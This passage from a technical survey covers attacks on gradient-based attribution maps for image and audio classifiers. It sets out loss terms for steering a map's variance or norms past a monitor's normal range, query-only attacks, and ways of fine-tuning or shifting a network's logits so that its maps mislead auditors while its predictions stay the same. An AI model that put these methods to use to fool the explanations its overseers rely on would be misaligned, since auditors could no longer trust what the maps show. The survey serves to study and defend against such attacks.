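- gradient times input,
- integrated gradients,
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network,
- layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP,
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data.

Each attack used two test images drawn at random, with the map of one as the target for the other. In one example, a picture of a dog ends up with the map of a cat. Attacks on integrated gradients took 500 steps, and attacks on the other methods took 1,500. The maps came close to their targets by all three similarity measures. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. The gradient attack gave comparable results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

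The output changed too little for a shift in confidence to explain the new maps. But Dombrowski and colleagues also summed each map's absolute values over the colour channels and then rescaled the map, so its L1 norm was again fixed at 1.

Their experiments still say something about spread. For any two maps $a$ and $b$, the standard deviations differ by at most the root of the mean squared error between them:

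$$|\mathrm{sd}(a) - \mathrm{sd}(b)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(a, b)}$$

An attack that brings the normalised map close to its target also brings the map's standard deviation close to the target's, if the remaining error is small compared with the standard deviation. The L2 norm of a normalised map equals the ratio $\|a\|_2/\|a\|_1$, where $a$ is the map before normalisation. These experiments are therefore evidence that attackers can steer how concentrated a map is, but not that they can steer how large its norms are.

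### Aiming at the variance or a norm

An attacker interested in a summary can put it into the loss directly. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the attribution map before normalisation, with mean $\mu$, and let $J$ be its Jacobian, the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ says how fast score $i$ changes with input value $j$. Differentiating the variance gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_j} = \frac{2}{d}\sum_i (\varphi_i - \mu)\left(J_{ij} - \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

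The term with $\partial \mu/\partial x_j$ drops out because the deviations $\varphi_i - \mu$ add up to zero. In matrix form, with the corresponding results for the norms,

$$\nabla V = \frac{2}{d} J^\top(\varphi - \mu \mathbf{1}), \qquad \nabla \|\varphi\|_2 = \frac{J^\top \varphi}{\|\varphi\|_2}, \qquad \nabla \|\varphi\|_1 = J^\top \mathrm{sign}(\varphi)$$

The L2 formula requires a nonzero map, and the L1 formula requires every score to be nonzero. For the plain gradient, $J$ is the Hessian, and the first formula agrees with the rate of change given in the previous section.

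To hold the output fixed, the attacker removes the part of $\nabla V$ that points along the output's gradient:

$$u = \nabla V - \frac{\nabla V \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g$$

Take $g(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2 + 10x_1x_2$ at the point $(0, 0)$. The gradient map is $(3, 1)$, its variance is 1, and the formulas give $\nabla V = (-10, 10)$ and $u = (-4, 12)$. These are the effects of a step of length 0.01:

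| Direction of the step | New map | Variance | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along $\nabla V$ | (3.07, 0.93) | 1.15 | −0.0146 |
| Along $u$ | (3.09, 0.97) | 1.13 | −0.0003 |
| Against $u$ | (2.91, 1.03) | 0.88 | −0.0003 |

Holding the output almost fixed weakens the attack only slightly here. The variance rises by 13% instead of 15%, and the output changes about 50 times less.

The computation is practical even for large images because the attacker doesn't need to form the full Hessian. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, the Hessian has about 23 billion entries. The attacker instead computes $v = \varphi - \mu\mathbf{1}$, treats it as a constant, and differentiates the scalar $v \cdot \varphi(x)$, which gives $J^\top v$. For the plain gradient, this takes one more backward pass. On a ReLU network, the attacker would again need the softplus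 copy.

Other attribution methods have other Jacobians. For gradient times input it is

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(\nabla g) + \mathrm{diag}(x)\,H$$

where diag places a list of numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. The first part remains even if the Hessian is zero, so this map can change in a linear model. With $g = x_1 + x_2$, moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 0.9)$ keeps the output at 2 but raises the variance of the map from 0 to 0.01.

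Attacking leave-one-out doesn't require second derivatives. Each score is the difference between two outputs, so the ordinary gradients of those outputs give the map's Jacobian. But each step takes one backward pass per feature plus one for the intact image, or 3,073 passes for a CIFAR-10 image.

Some methods give a summary the same value for every image, so an attacker can't change it and a monitor can't learn anything from it. The version of LRP that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked starts with a relevance of 1 at the predicted class and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in nonnegative shares. As long as no division by zero occurs, the pixel scores are nonnegative and add up to 1, so their L1 norm is always 1. Their variance and L2 norm can still change.

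An attacker also can't increase the norm of a fixed ReLU network's plain gradient without limit, because the network has finitely many linear pieces and therefore a largest gradient. Sarpong and Commey, summarizing the two attack papers, write that a small perturbation can change the map by an amount that "can be made arbitrarily large". They offer no proof, and the claim can't be true for the gradient of such a network.

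### Raising the number, holding it, or keeping it normal

Each goal an attacker may have for a summary requires a different term in the loss. Below, $V_0$ is the original variance, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the range a monitor accepts.

| Aim | Term to minimise | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the variance | $V(x)$ | Someone falsely claiming that a model trained on their photograph |
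| Raise the variance | $-V(x)$ | Someone trying to make a detector reject ordinary images |
| Move the map, hold the variance | $\|\varphi(x) - h^t\|^2 + \lambda(V(x) - V_0)^2$ | Someone misleading a reader without alarming a monitor |
| Stay in the normal range | $\max(0, V(x) - u)^2 + \max(0, l - V(x))^2$ | Someone passing an adversarial image through a detector |

The first three rows include a penalty on changes to the output. The last row replaces that penalty with a term that rewards the new label, because the attacker wants the label to change.

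Lowering the variance may not be enough for the false claimant. The invented plain image from earlier has a variance that averages 4 when it is not in the training data, and the verdict switches at about 2.8. If positive and negative scores nearly cancel, going from 4 to 2.8 takes a 16% cut in the L2 norm, which requires $Mr$ to be at least 0.18 under the curvature bound from the previous section. But an auditor who uses shadow models would train and test them on the altered photograph. If the alteration lowers the variance there too, both of the auditor's curves also move down, so the claimant needs a change that affects the company's model much more than the auditor's models.

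Keeping the variance fixed while changing the map adds one constraint, which removes only one of the thousands of directions available to the attacker. The target map must also have the same variance as the original. An attacker can always rescale the target to achieve this without altering the heat map, but the network may not have gradients of that size near the image. If the monitor tracks both the L1 and L2 norms, rescaling isn't enough because it leaves their ratio unchanged. The attacker then needs a target that is as concentrated as the original map.

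The dispersion detectors of Yang and colleagues use the interquartile range, so an attacker needs to keep that measure within its normal range. It is harder to optimise than the variance because its derivative depends only on the scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and different pixels may be at those percentiles after every step. An attacker could instead minimise the standard deviation and check the interquartile range during the search.

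Some attacks already do something similar. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) computes a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the attribution map close to that of the unaltered image. If the L2 distance between the two maps is at most $r$, their L2 norms differ by at most $r$ and their standard deviations by at most $r/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who closely matches the raw scores, rather than a rescaled picture of them, therefore also keeps the summaries close to those of the unaltered image.

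A search found no attacks that target a map's variance or norm, though it was not exhaustive. The claim that input changes can control these numbers rests on the derivation above and on experiments with whole maps.

The closest work measures the norm of the difference between two maps rather than the norm of each map. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) describes training methods that use the L1 or L2 norm of the difference between the maps before and after an attack. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) also uses the L1 norm to measure how much a map changes, and trains the network on images altered by an attribution attack. The norm of the difference can be large even when the two maps have the same norm. For example, the L1 distance between $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 3)$ is 8, but both maps have an L1 norm of 4. *Jacobian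 Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) reduces the size of the gradient itself, but does so by training the network, not by editing the input.

### Attacks without the network's weights

All the derivatives above require the weights. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe a one-step attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations, plus a supply of other images. For a picture of a dog, it works like this:

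1. The attacker asks the model for its second most likely class, say cat.
2. From the available cat pictures, the attacker takes the one that the model is most confident about and requests its attribution map.
3. The attacker keeps a fraction $k$ of that picture's positive features, those with the highest scores.
4. At those positions, the attacker blends the two pictures, with a weight $\alpha$ on the cat and $1 - \alpha$ on the dog.

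Pesce and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. They measure success by adding up the absolute differences between the old and new scores and dividing by the old map's total. For comparison they added Gaussian noise to the images. These are some of their results for saliency maps:

| Network | Change to the image | $\alpha$ | $k$ | Change in map | Change in confidence |
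|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | EXIAA | 0.03 | 20% | 56.4% | 1.47% |
| ResNet-18 | Noise | 0.03 | 20% | 45.7% | 0.62% |
| ResNet-18 | Noise | 0.06 | 20% | 58.3% | 1.30% |
| ViT-B16 | EXIAA | 0.03 | 20% | 57.7% | 0.93% |
| ViT-B16 | Noise | 0.03 | 20% | 30.3% | 0.29% |
| ViT-B16 | Noise | 0.09 | 15% | 57.4% | 0.92% |

At equal settings, the attack generally changes the maps more than noise does, especially on the transformer, and Pesce and colleagues conclude that it significantly outperforms the noise baseline. But it also changes the confidence more. Stronger noise produces about the same change in the map for about the same change in confidence, or slightly less. With DeepLIFT SHAP on ResNet-18 and only 1% of the features, noise changes the map more even at equal settings (15.1% versus 11.5%). The attack's advantage may instead be that it is harder to see than the stronger noise,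 but establishing this would require comparing image quality at equal map change.

The measure also combines changes in the size of the scores with changes in their arrangement, which matter separately for a summary. Halving every score counts as a change of 50%, although the heat map looks the same. Reversing $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 0, 1, 3)$ counts as 200%, although every norm is the same. For a single image, a change of 56.4% means that the L1 norm has risen or fallen by at most 56.4%, and it may not have changed at all.

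Someone who receives the map's scores can compute its variance, so a summary could be attacked through queries too. The attacker would nudge the image in a random direction $v$, request the maps on both sides, and estimate the slope as

$$\frac{V(x + tv) - V(x - tv)}{2t}$$

Testing each direction requires two maps, and the two queries that produce them also show how the output responds. Steering a single number this way is easier than matching a target map with thousands of scores, but the approach needs many queries, which a service can limit or log.

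### Inaudible changes to recordings

Most of these experiments use photographs, where a limit on each pixel is a rough stand-in for what people can see. Hearing works differently, because a loud sound masks quieter ones near it in pitch. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, build this into an attack on detectors of AI-generated songs. Their loss has three parts:

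$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{explain}} + \lambda_{\text{aud}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{audibility}} + \lambda_{\text{pred}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

The attack minimises a loss with three terms. The first is the cosine similarity between the old and new maps. The second penalises the added sound only where it exceeds a masking threshold computed from the original recording. The third penalises changes in the prediction. As with images, the optimisation needs second derivatives.

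They took 100 recordings from the SONICS dataset and attacked Grad-CAM and LRP maps on three detectors. VGGish is a convolutional network, while AST and SpecTTTra use attention, the mechanism behind transformers. For comparison they ran X-Shift, which pushes the map towards an irrelevant region, and a standard attack (PGD) that limits the size of the change but ignores hearing. PESQ, an automatic estimate of audio quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5, had these medians:

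| Detector | Masked attack | X-Shift | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 4.43 | 3.78 | 2.84 |
| AST | 4.06 | 3.87 | 2.77 |
| SpecTTTra | 3.77 | 3.74 | 2.76 |

The advantage over PGD is clear on all six of the quality measures used by Kitłowski and colleagues, but the advantage over X-Shift is unclear because X-Shift scored better on three of the six for SpecTTTra. All six are computed scores, and they report no listening test, so it is still unknown whether people would notice the changes.

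How far the maps moved is harder to tell. They combine the cosine similarity $C$, the overlap $T$ of the top-scoring parts and the audio quality $Q$ into one score,

$$\left(1 - \frac{C + T}{2}\right) Q$$

which they set to zero if the label changes, and they report only how the configurations rank. An attack can rank low because it barely moves the map or because it sounds bad. AST was the easiest to attack, with a mean rank of 3.0, followed by VGGish at 4.2 and SpecTTTra at 7.8. Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that attention-based models are more vulnerable than convolutional ones, but SpecTTTra is attention-based and was the most resistant of the three.

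Dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than quiet recordings with pauses, probably because it masks more added sound. The study doesn't measure norms, since cosine similarity and top-ten overlap both stay the same when every score doubles. Its term "variance reduction" refers to how much maps differ between recordings, not to the spread of scores within a map.

If an attacker only has to get past an automatic threshold and nobody looks at the picture or listens to the recording, the change to the input can be larger.

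### From one attribution method to another

An attacker who doesn't know which method will produce the map needs an attack on one method to work on others. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, tested this with the target-map attack on VGG-16. They altered 100 images to fool guided backpropagation, then computed LRP maps for them. The LRP maps moved much less towards the target, which agrees with 2018 results by Zhang and colleagues.

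In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) found that attacks transferred weakly even between closely related attribution methods. Their method integrates gradients along a curved path through realistic images, while ordinary integrated gradients uses a straight line. They attacked the straight-line version on VGG-16 with photographs of pets and measured the structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack. The similarity was 0.43 for ordinary integrated gradients, 0.64 for a version that averages over noisy copies of the image, and 0.87 for the curved path. They didn't aim the attack at the curved path, so the 0.87 is evidence of weak transfer but doesn't show that the new method would withstand an attack designed for it. The autoencoder that supplies the path also removes noise from its inputs, which may explain part of the effect.

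Which method is easiest to attack directly also depends on the experiment. Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest to attack of the three methods they tested. In Rieger and Hansen's tests, integrated gradients moved furthest, with the attack raising the map's correlation with the target by 0.82, compared with 0.81 for LRP, 0.77 for guided backpropagation and 0.74 for the plain gradient. The two teams used different networks and different measures. Ghorbani and colleagues measured how far the map had moved from the original, while Rieger and Hansen measured how close it had come to a target.

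An attack on a norm might transfer better than an attack on a pattern, at least between the plain gradient and gradient times input. If a perturbation raises every entry of the gradient by 10% and hardly alters the pixels, the gradient times input scores also rise by about 10%. Integrated gradients should change less, because it averages gradients along the whole path from the baseline, and a small change to the image barely shifts the early part of that path.

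## Changing the model without changing its predictions

The attacks in the previous section altered one input at a time. Someone who controls the network can alter the attribution maps for every input at once, because a network's predictions don't determine its gradients. For maps of a single logit, this follows from the softmax formula.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If someone adds the same function $q(x)$ to every logit, the factor $e^{q}$ cancels:

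$$\frac{e^{S_c + q}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + q}} = \frac{e^{q}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{q} \sum_j e^{S_j}} = P_c$$

Adding the same function $q(x)$ to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged on every input, but the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla S_c + \nabla q$. Since $q$ can be any function, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own.

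Suppose that the map $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ from the earlier table is the gradient of a logit:

| $q(x)$ | Added to the map | New map | L1 | L2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.16 | 1.5 |
| $-3x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + 3x_4$ | (−3, −1, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 1, 3) | 4 | 3.16 | 1.5 |
| $7x_1 - x_2$ | (7, −1, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 18.75 |

Adding $(-3, -1, 1, 3)$ produces the reversed map from the earlier table, which assigns attributions to the wrong features but leaves every summary unchanged. Adding $(7, -1, 0, 0)$ multiplies the variance by 12.5. Subtracting $S_c$ from every logit would make the map for class $c$ blank, with zero variance and zero norms, without changing the network's predictions.

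Since $q$ can vary from input to input, it can change some maps more than others. In the membership example, multiplying every map by the same number couldn't mislead an auditor who uses a single threshold, but a shift could. However, the shift is the same for every class, so the gradient of $S_c - S_j$ doesn't change, and choosing the map for "dog" also determines how the map for "cat" will change.

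Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19, an image network trained on ImageNet. Their $q$ was a multiple of the total activity in the top left cell of the last pooling layer. The highlighted region in the Grad-CAM maps of the logits moved to the upper left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the maps of the probabilities didn't change. Lerma and Lucas show a few pictures as a proof of concept.

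It is slightly odd that the maps moved to the corner, because Grad-CAM, as Selvaraju and colleagues define it, averages the gradient over all positions. With that averaging, this $q$ would raise the weight of every feature map by the same amount and brighten every active region. Lerma and Lucas may therefore have used a version that keeps the positions separate.

More training wouldn't undo the change. The loss doesn't depend on $q$, so training would adjust the other weights exactly as it would in the original network. Lerma and Lucas contrast their result with the Clever Hans effect, as when a network recognises horses by a watermark on the horse pictures. A map that highlights the watermark correctly exposes a fault in the network, whereas a bright corner in the map for their altered VGG19 has nothing to do with how the network decides.

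These differences can also arise without an attacker. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a final linear layer. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in this layer shifts all the logits equally, so infinitely many final layers have exactly the same loss. The researchers compared two of these layers on grids of pictures from different classes, measuring how much of the positive score in an LRP map fell on the correct picture. The share was 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) similarly argues that changing the final weights in this way can arbitrarily brighten or dim class activation maps, the family of heat maps that includes Grad-CAM.

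Gairola and colleagues also trained the final layer with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and does penalise a shift common to all classes. The resulting maps were better localised, and more concentrated by both the Gini index and entropy. The normal values of these measures therefore depend on the loss function used to train the final layer.

### The part of a logit map that predictions don't fix

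The softmax formula splits a logit's gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla S_c = \nabla \ln P_c + \nabla L, \qquad L(x) = \ln \sum_j e^{S_j(x)}$$

The probabilities determine $\nabla \ln P_c$ but place no constraint on $\nabla L$, because adding $q$ to every logit adds $q$ to $L$ without changing them. With two classes, $\nabla \ln P_c$ equals $(1 - P_c)$ times the gradient of the logit difference, so at 99% certainty it is a hundredth of that gradient. The logit map of a confident prediction can therefore consist almost entirely of $\nabla L$.

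This makes it puzzling that the logit maps of ordinary networks often highlight sensible parts of the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also behaves like the logarithm of a probability density, which measures how typical the picture is of its class. If so, a logit map shows which changes would make a dog picture more typical of dogs, not why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

They tested the idea with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100. Training the network so that this implied density matched the data more closely made the gradient maps clearer and better at identifying unimportant pixels, while training it to match less closely made the maps noisier. Penalising the size of the gradient during training worked about as well as improving the match.

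Accuracy did not predict the quality of the maps. The ordinary network was right 78.0% of the time, the one with the worse match 74.9%, and the one with the better match 72.2%. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients if they can, and leave open why ordinary training produces a reasonable match.

### Multiplying every logit

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number $a$ keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class stays the same. The heat map also looks the same, as with the halved scores in the earlier table, but the norm of every logit gradient is multiplied by $a$ and the variance by $a^2$.

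Rescaling the logits changes the network's confidence. If a two-class network gives its answer a probability of 90%, doubling the logits raises this to 98.8% and halving them lowers it to 75%. Only someone who sees the probabilities as well as the labels could notice the change. Engineers also rescale logits for legitimate reasons, to make a network's confidence match how often it is right. If the attribution variance jumps from one version of a model to the next, it may therefore be only because someone recalibrated the model.

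### Explaining the probability instead

Mapping the probability instead of the logit removes the effect of a shift $q$ common to all logits. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) prove this. The gradient of the probability depends on the logit gradients only through the difference $\nabla S_c - \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j$. Adding $\nabla q$ to every logit gradient adds $\nabla q - \sum_j P_j \nabla q$ to this difference, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of the usual training loss, $-\ln P_c$, is unaffected for the same reason. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives a corresponding result for Grad-CAM: before the method discards negative values, its map of a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the classes' logit maps.

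Suppose a network has two classes with the logit maps $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and gives the first class a probability of 0.9. The gradient of the logit difference is $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, and multiplying it by $P(1 - P) = 0.09$ gives the probability map $(0.18, 0, 0, 0)$. Adding $(-3, -1, 1, 3)$ to both logit maps doesn't change the probability map. The probability map is also correctly zero for $x_2$, which raises both logits equally and so doesn't affect the decision.

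Lerma and Lucas think Grad-CAM may work better with logits, because probability gradients vanish when the prediction is nearly certain. They prefer probabilities for integrated gradients, which also collects gradients from points along its path where the prediction is less certain.

Rescaling the logits also changes probability maps. In the two-class example, doubling the logits shrinks the map from $(0.18, 0, 0, 0)$ to about $(0.048, 0, 0, 0)$ and makes its variance about 14 times smaller. At the decision boundary, the same doubling would double the map. Rescaling can therefore raise the variance for uncertain predictions and lower it for confident ones.

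A map based on the loss can also change even when the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the loss, similar to the ripple in the earlier two-variable example. They also note that the loss and its gradient are both close to zero for very confident predictions, so a little noise from training can dominate the map.

### Directions that the data never take

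The sine wave changes the loss slightly, but if the data don't vary in some directions, a network's gradients can change while its outputs on all of the data stay exactly the same. Suppose that $x_3$ and $x_4$ are always 0, like pixels in a black border, and that a class has the logit $3x_1 + x_2$. Adding $ux_3 + vx_4$ to the logit changes no output on the data, but it changes the map from $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ to $(3, 1, u, v)$.

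The L2 norm is now $\sqrt{10 + u^2 + v^2}$, which is at least 3.16 and has no upper limit. The variance can fall from 1.5 to 0.5 if $u$ and $v$ are both 2, and it can also rise without limit. The term can be added to only one logit, which changes probability maps too.

Real photographs don't usually have pixels that are always black. But random pixel values hardly ever look like a photograph, so researchers expect real images to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Training fixes how the output changes along this surface but not how it changes when the input moves off it. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that:

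1. The data lie exactly on a smooth surface that has $d$ dimensions and is closed, meaning that it includes its limit points.
2. The number of input features, $D$, is much larger than $d$.
3. The derivatives of the classifier $g$ are bounded.
4. The map explains the output before the softmax, and someone has rescaled all maps so that every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

For any target map $h^t$, which may differ from input to input, there is then another classifier $\tilde g$ that has exactly the same outputs as $g$ on the surface and whose gradient map $h_{\tilde g}$ satisfies

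$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(h_{\tilde g}(x),\ h^t(x)\big) \le \frac{d}{D}$$

at every point $x$ of the surface. Anders and colleagues prove similar results for gradient times input and for a version of LRP.

The proof generalises the example with the black border. It uses coordinates in which the surface is locally flat, then adds a term for each direction that leads off the surface. Each term is zero on the surface and has whatever slope is needed to match the target in its direction. Errors can remain only in the $d$ directions along the surface. The squared error in each of these is at most 1, so the mean squared error over all $D$ directions is at most $d/D$.

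The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that a particular network can represent it or that training will find it. The bound can also be loose. FashionMNIST's clothing images have 784 pixels, and Anders and colleagues approximate the surface near each one with a 30-dimensional plane. That makes $d/D$ about 0.038, so the bound allows a typical error of 0.2 in scores that never exceed 0.5. If real images lie near the surface rather than exactly on it, the outputs will also change slightly. For example, a slope of 5 away from the surface changes the output by 0.05 for an image 0.01 away from it.

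The rescaling in the fourth assumption would change the norms and the variance. In the construction, the part of the gradient along the surface sets a minimum for the L2 norm. The slopes off the surface can take any value, so the norm has no maximum, as in the black-border example.

Their credit example shows that a summary can sometimes expose the problem. Applicants' taxes are always 40% of their income, so a classifier with weights of 0.9 for gender, 0.1 for income and 0 for taxes makes the same decisions as one with weights of 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. Gender accounts for 90% of the total in the first model's gradient map but less than 0.1% in the second's. But the L1 norm also grows from 1 to 1,401, which a monitor with a sensible reference value would detect.

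Anders and colleagues trained copies of image networks to keep the originals' outputs but produce attribution maps shaped like the number 42. On test images, the maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to this target. One altered network produced the false pattern under the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The mean squared change in the predicted probabilities stayed below 0.01 throughout.

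They report that accuracy changed by about 0.2%. That figure fits the results on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but their table shows losses of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

To check the explanation, they estimated the surface around each image and removed the part of the gradient that points away from it. The maps of the original and altered networks then looked similar again, which suggests that most of the manipulation was in directions off the surface. They also rescaled every map to sum to one before comparing them, so the experiments don't show how much the norms changed.

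### Fine-tuning networks to change their maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already shown that ordinary fine-tuning can do this to large networks. They continued training three pretrained ImageNet classifiers with a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

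where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the map term. That term rewarded one of four outcomes: scores in a fixed region such as the frame of the picture, low scores for the pixels that had ranked highest, a centre of mass far from the original one, or maps swapped between two classes.

The table gives the share of 10,000 validation images for which the map manipulation succeeded, followed by the loss of accuracy in percentage points. LRP here refers to maps displayed at a late layer of the network.

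| Aim | Method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed region | Grad-CAM | 89% (0.9) | 97% (1.9) | 82% (0.7) |
| Fixed region | LRP | 88% (0.6) | 83% (3.1) | 27% (1.9) |
| Lower top scores | Grad-CAM | 96% (0.3) | 100% (1.4) | 98% (1.3) |
| Lower top scores | LRP | 96% (0.8) | 62% (2.4) | 54% (2.1) |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 81% (1.8) | 67% (1.4) | 73% (2.0) |
| Move the centre | LRP | 100% (2.0) | 63% (2.7) | 52% (1.6) |

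Heo and colleagues set their own thresholds for success, and some are lenient. For instance, an attack meant to move the map's centre succeeds if the centre shifts by a tenth of the image's diagonal. Swapping the elephant and fire engine maps with each other was harder. With LRP, the swap succeeded about 95% of the time on VGG19, about a third of the time on ResNet50 and never on DenseNet121.

The changes apply to images not used in fine-tuning, so the networks hadn't just memorised false maps for particular pictures. Manipulating the LRP maps often changed the Grad-CAM maps too, but the reverse was less common. Adding random noise to the weights of one manipulated network didn't restore the maps, and it affected accuracy about as much as it did in the original network.

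Networks with similar accuracy can make different predictions. A network that loses two points of accuracy may misclassify some images it used to get right while correcting some of its earlier mistakes, and the table doesn't show how many answers changed. The softmax shift, by comparison, preserves every probability exactly.

Fine-tuning may also have changed how the network decides, in which case a different map would be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had manipulated. They removed parts of the images in order of importance and measured how much the predictions deteriorated. When the order came from the original network's maps, both networks' predictions deteriorated almost identically. When it came from the manipulated maps, the predictions deteriorated less than with a random order. The manipulated network therefore still seemed to rely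 on the same parts of the image, and its own maps were worse than random at finding them.

Srinivas and Fleuret think the softmax shift explains why this kind of manipulation works. A later experiment gives their view some indirect support. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) fine-tuned four ImageNet networks to highlight the frame of the picture. They measured the mean squared change in ordinary Grad-CAM maps of the class's logit and in Grad-CAM maps of that logit minus the average of all the other logits.

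| Map | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM of the logit | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Grad-CAM of the logit difference | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

A shift shared by all the classes cancels in the difference. Before fine-tuning, the two kinds of map were almost identical on all four networks, with a mean squared difference below 0.001. Fine-tuning moved the ordinary maps much further than the other kind on three of the networks, so a large part of the manipulation there was probably a shared shift. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, both kinds moved equally far, so something else must have changed.

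Piland and colleagues also designed their false map to match the average entropy that earlier work had measured for Grad-CAM maps from networks trained with human guidance on where to look. The map is a frame of 28 bright cells on a 7-by-7 grid, and its entropy on the normalised scale used earlier is $\ln 28 / \ln 49 \approx 0.86$. Someone checking the entropy would find a normal value, although the map highlights only the edge of the picture.

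Their results tables don't give the entropy of the maps that the fine-tuned networks produced, so it isn't clear how well the match held up. They compare classification performance only on a separate task, detecting fake irises, where networks trained on the false map scored 0.977 and networks trained on human annotations scored 0.972.

### What predictions and maps leave open

Each map from a manipulated network is the correct gradient of that network, so an auditor who recomputes it will get the same result. Heo and colleagues point out that the auditor also usually has no original network to compare with the manipulated one.

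If the maps explain logits, the auditor can't rule out that someone has added the same function to every logit. A map with normal variance can then highlight the wrong features, and the variance can be abnormal even though the network makes exactly the same predictions as before. If the maps explain probabilities, such a shift doesn't affect them, but the slopes away from the data are still unknown. An auditor who sees only labels doesn't know the scale of the logits, so they can learn little from the absolute size of a norm.

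Maps for every class would help, because the auditor could subtract one logit map from another to cancel any common shift. Running altered inputs through the network would also help. In the credit example, changing an applicant's income but not their taxes would make the output change sharply. For tests that remove pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend watching the probabilities or the accuracy, because a shift can also distort how the logits respond.

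Altered inputs usually lie off the data surface, where a network's behavior can change without affecting its predictions on real data. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues used this to manipulate LIME and SHAP, which don't use gradients.

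## Whether the weakness lies in gradients or in the network

If gradient maps are unstable because differentiation magnifies small fluctuations in the network's output, choosing another attribution method avoids the problem. If the network itself is unstable, other methods will produce unstable maps too, and only a different network will help. Researchers have argued for both views, and each has experimental support.

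*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) places the weakness in the gradient method. It attributes noisy gradient maps to gradient shattering, in which the gradients at neighbouring inputs can be almost unrelated. NoiseGrad adds random noise to the network's weights, computes a map for each altered copy and averages the maps. In tests on images of handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, the measure of how far a small perturbation could move the map was 0.076 for the plain gradient, 0.059 for SmoothGrad, 0.022 for NoiseGrad and 0.015 for NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad together. The trained network was the same throughout, though a NoiseGrad map describes the average of many altered copies rather than the network itself.

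In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) changed the network instead. They searched for the small perturbation that changes a map most without changing the label. The Pearson correlation between the original map and the worst altered map, averaged over 100 CIFAR-10 images, was 0.02 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for one trained on adversarial examples. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.55. This training also reduced accuracy somewhat.

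These experiments show that changing either the method or the network can make maps steadier, so they don't settle which causes the instability. Part of the dispute is about whether a map should show sensitivity or contribution. In the earlier sine example, both gradient maps are correct about sensitivity but misleading about how much $x_2$ contributed, because the ripple is only 0.001 high.

### Comparing inputs with similar outputs

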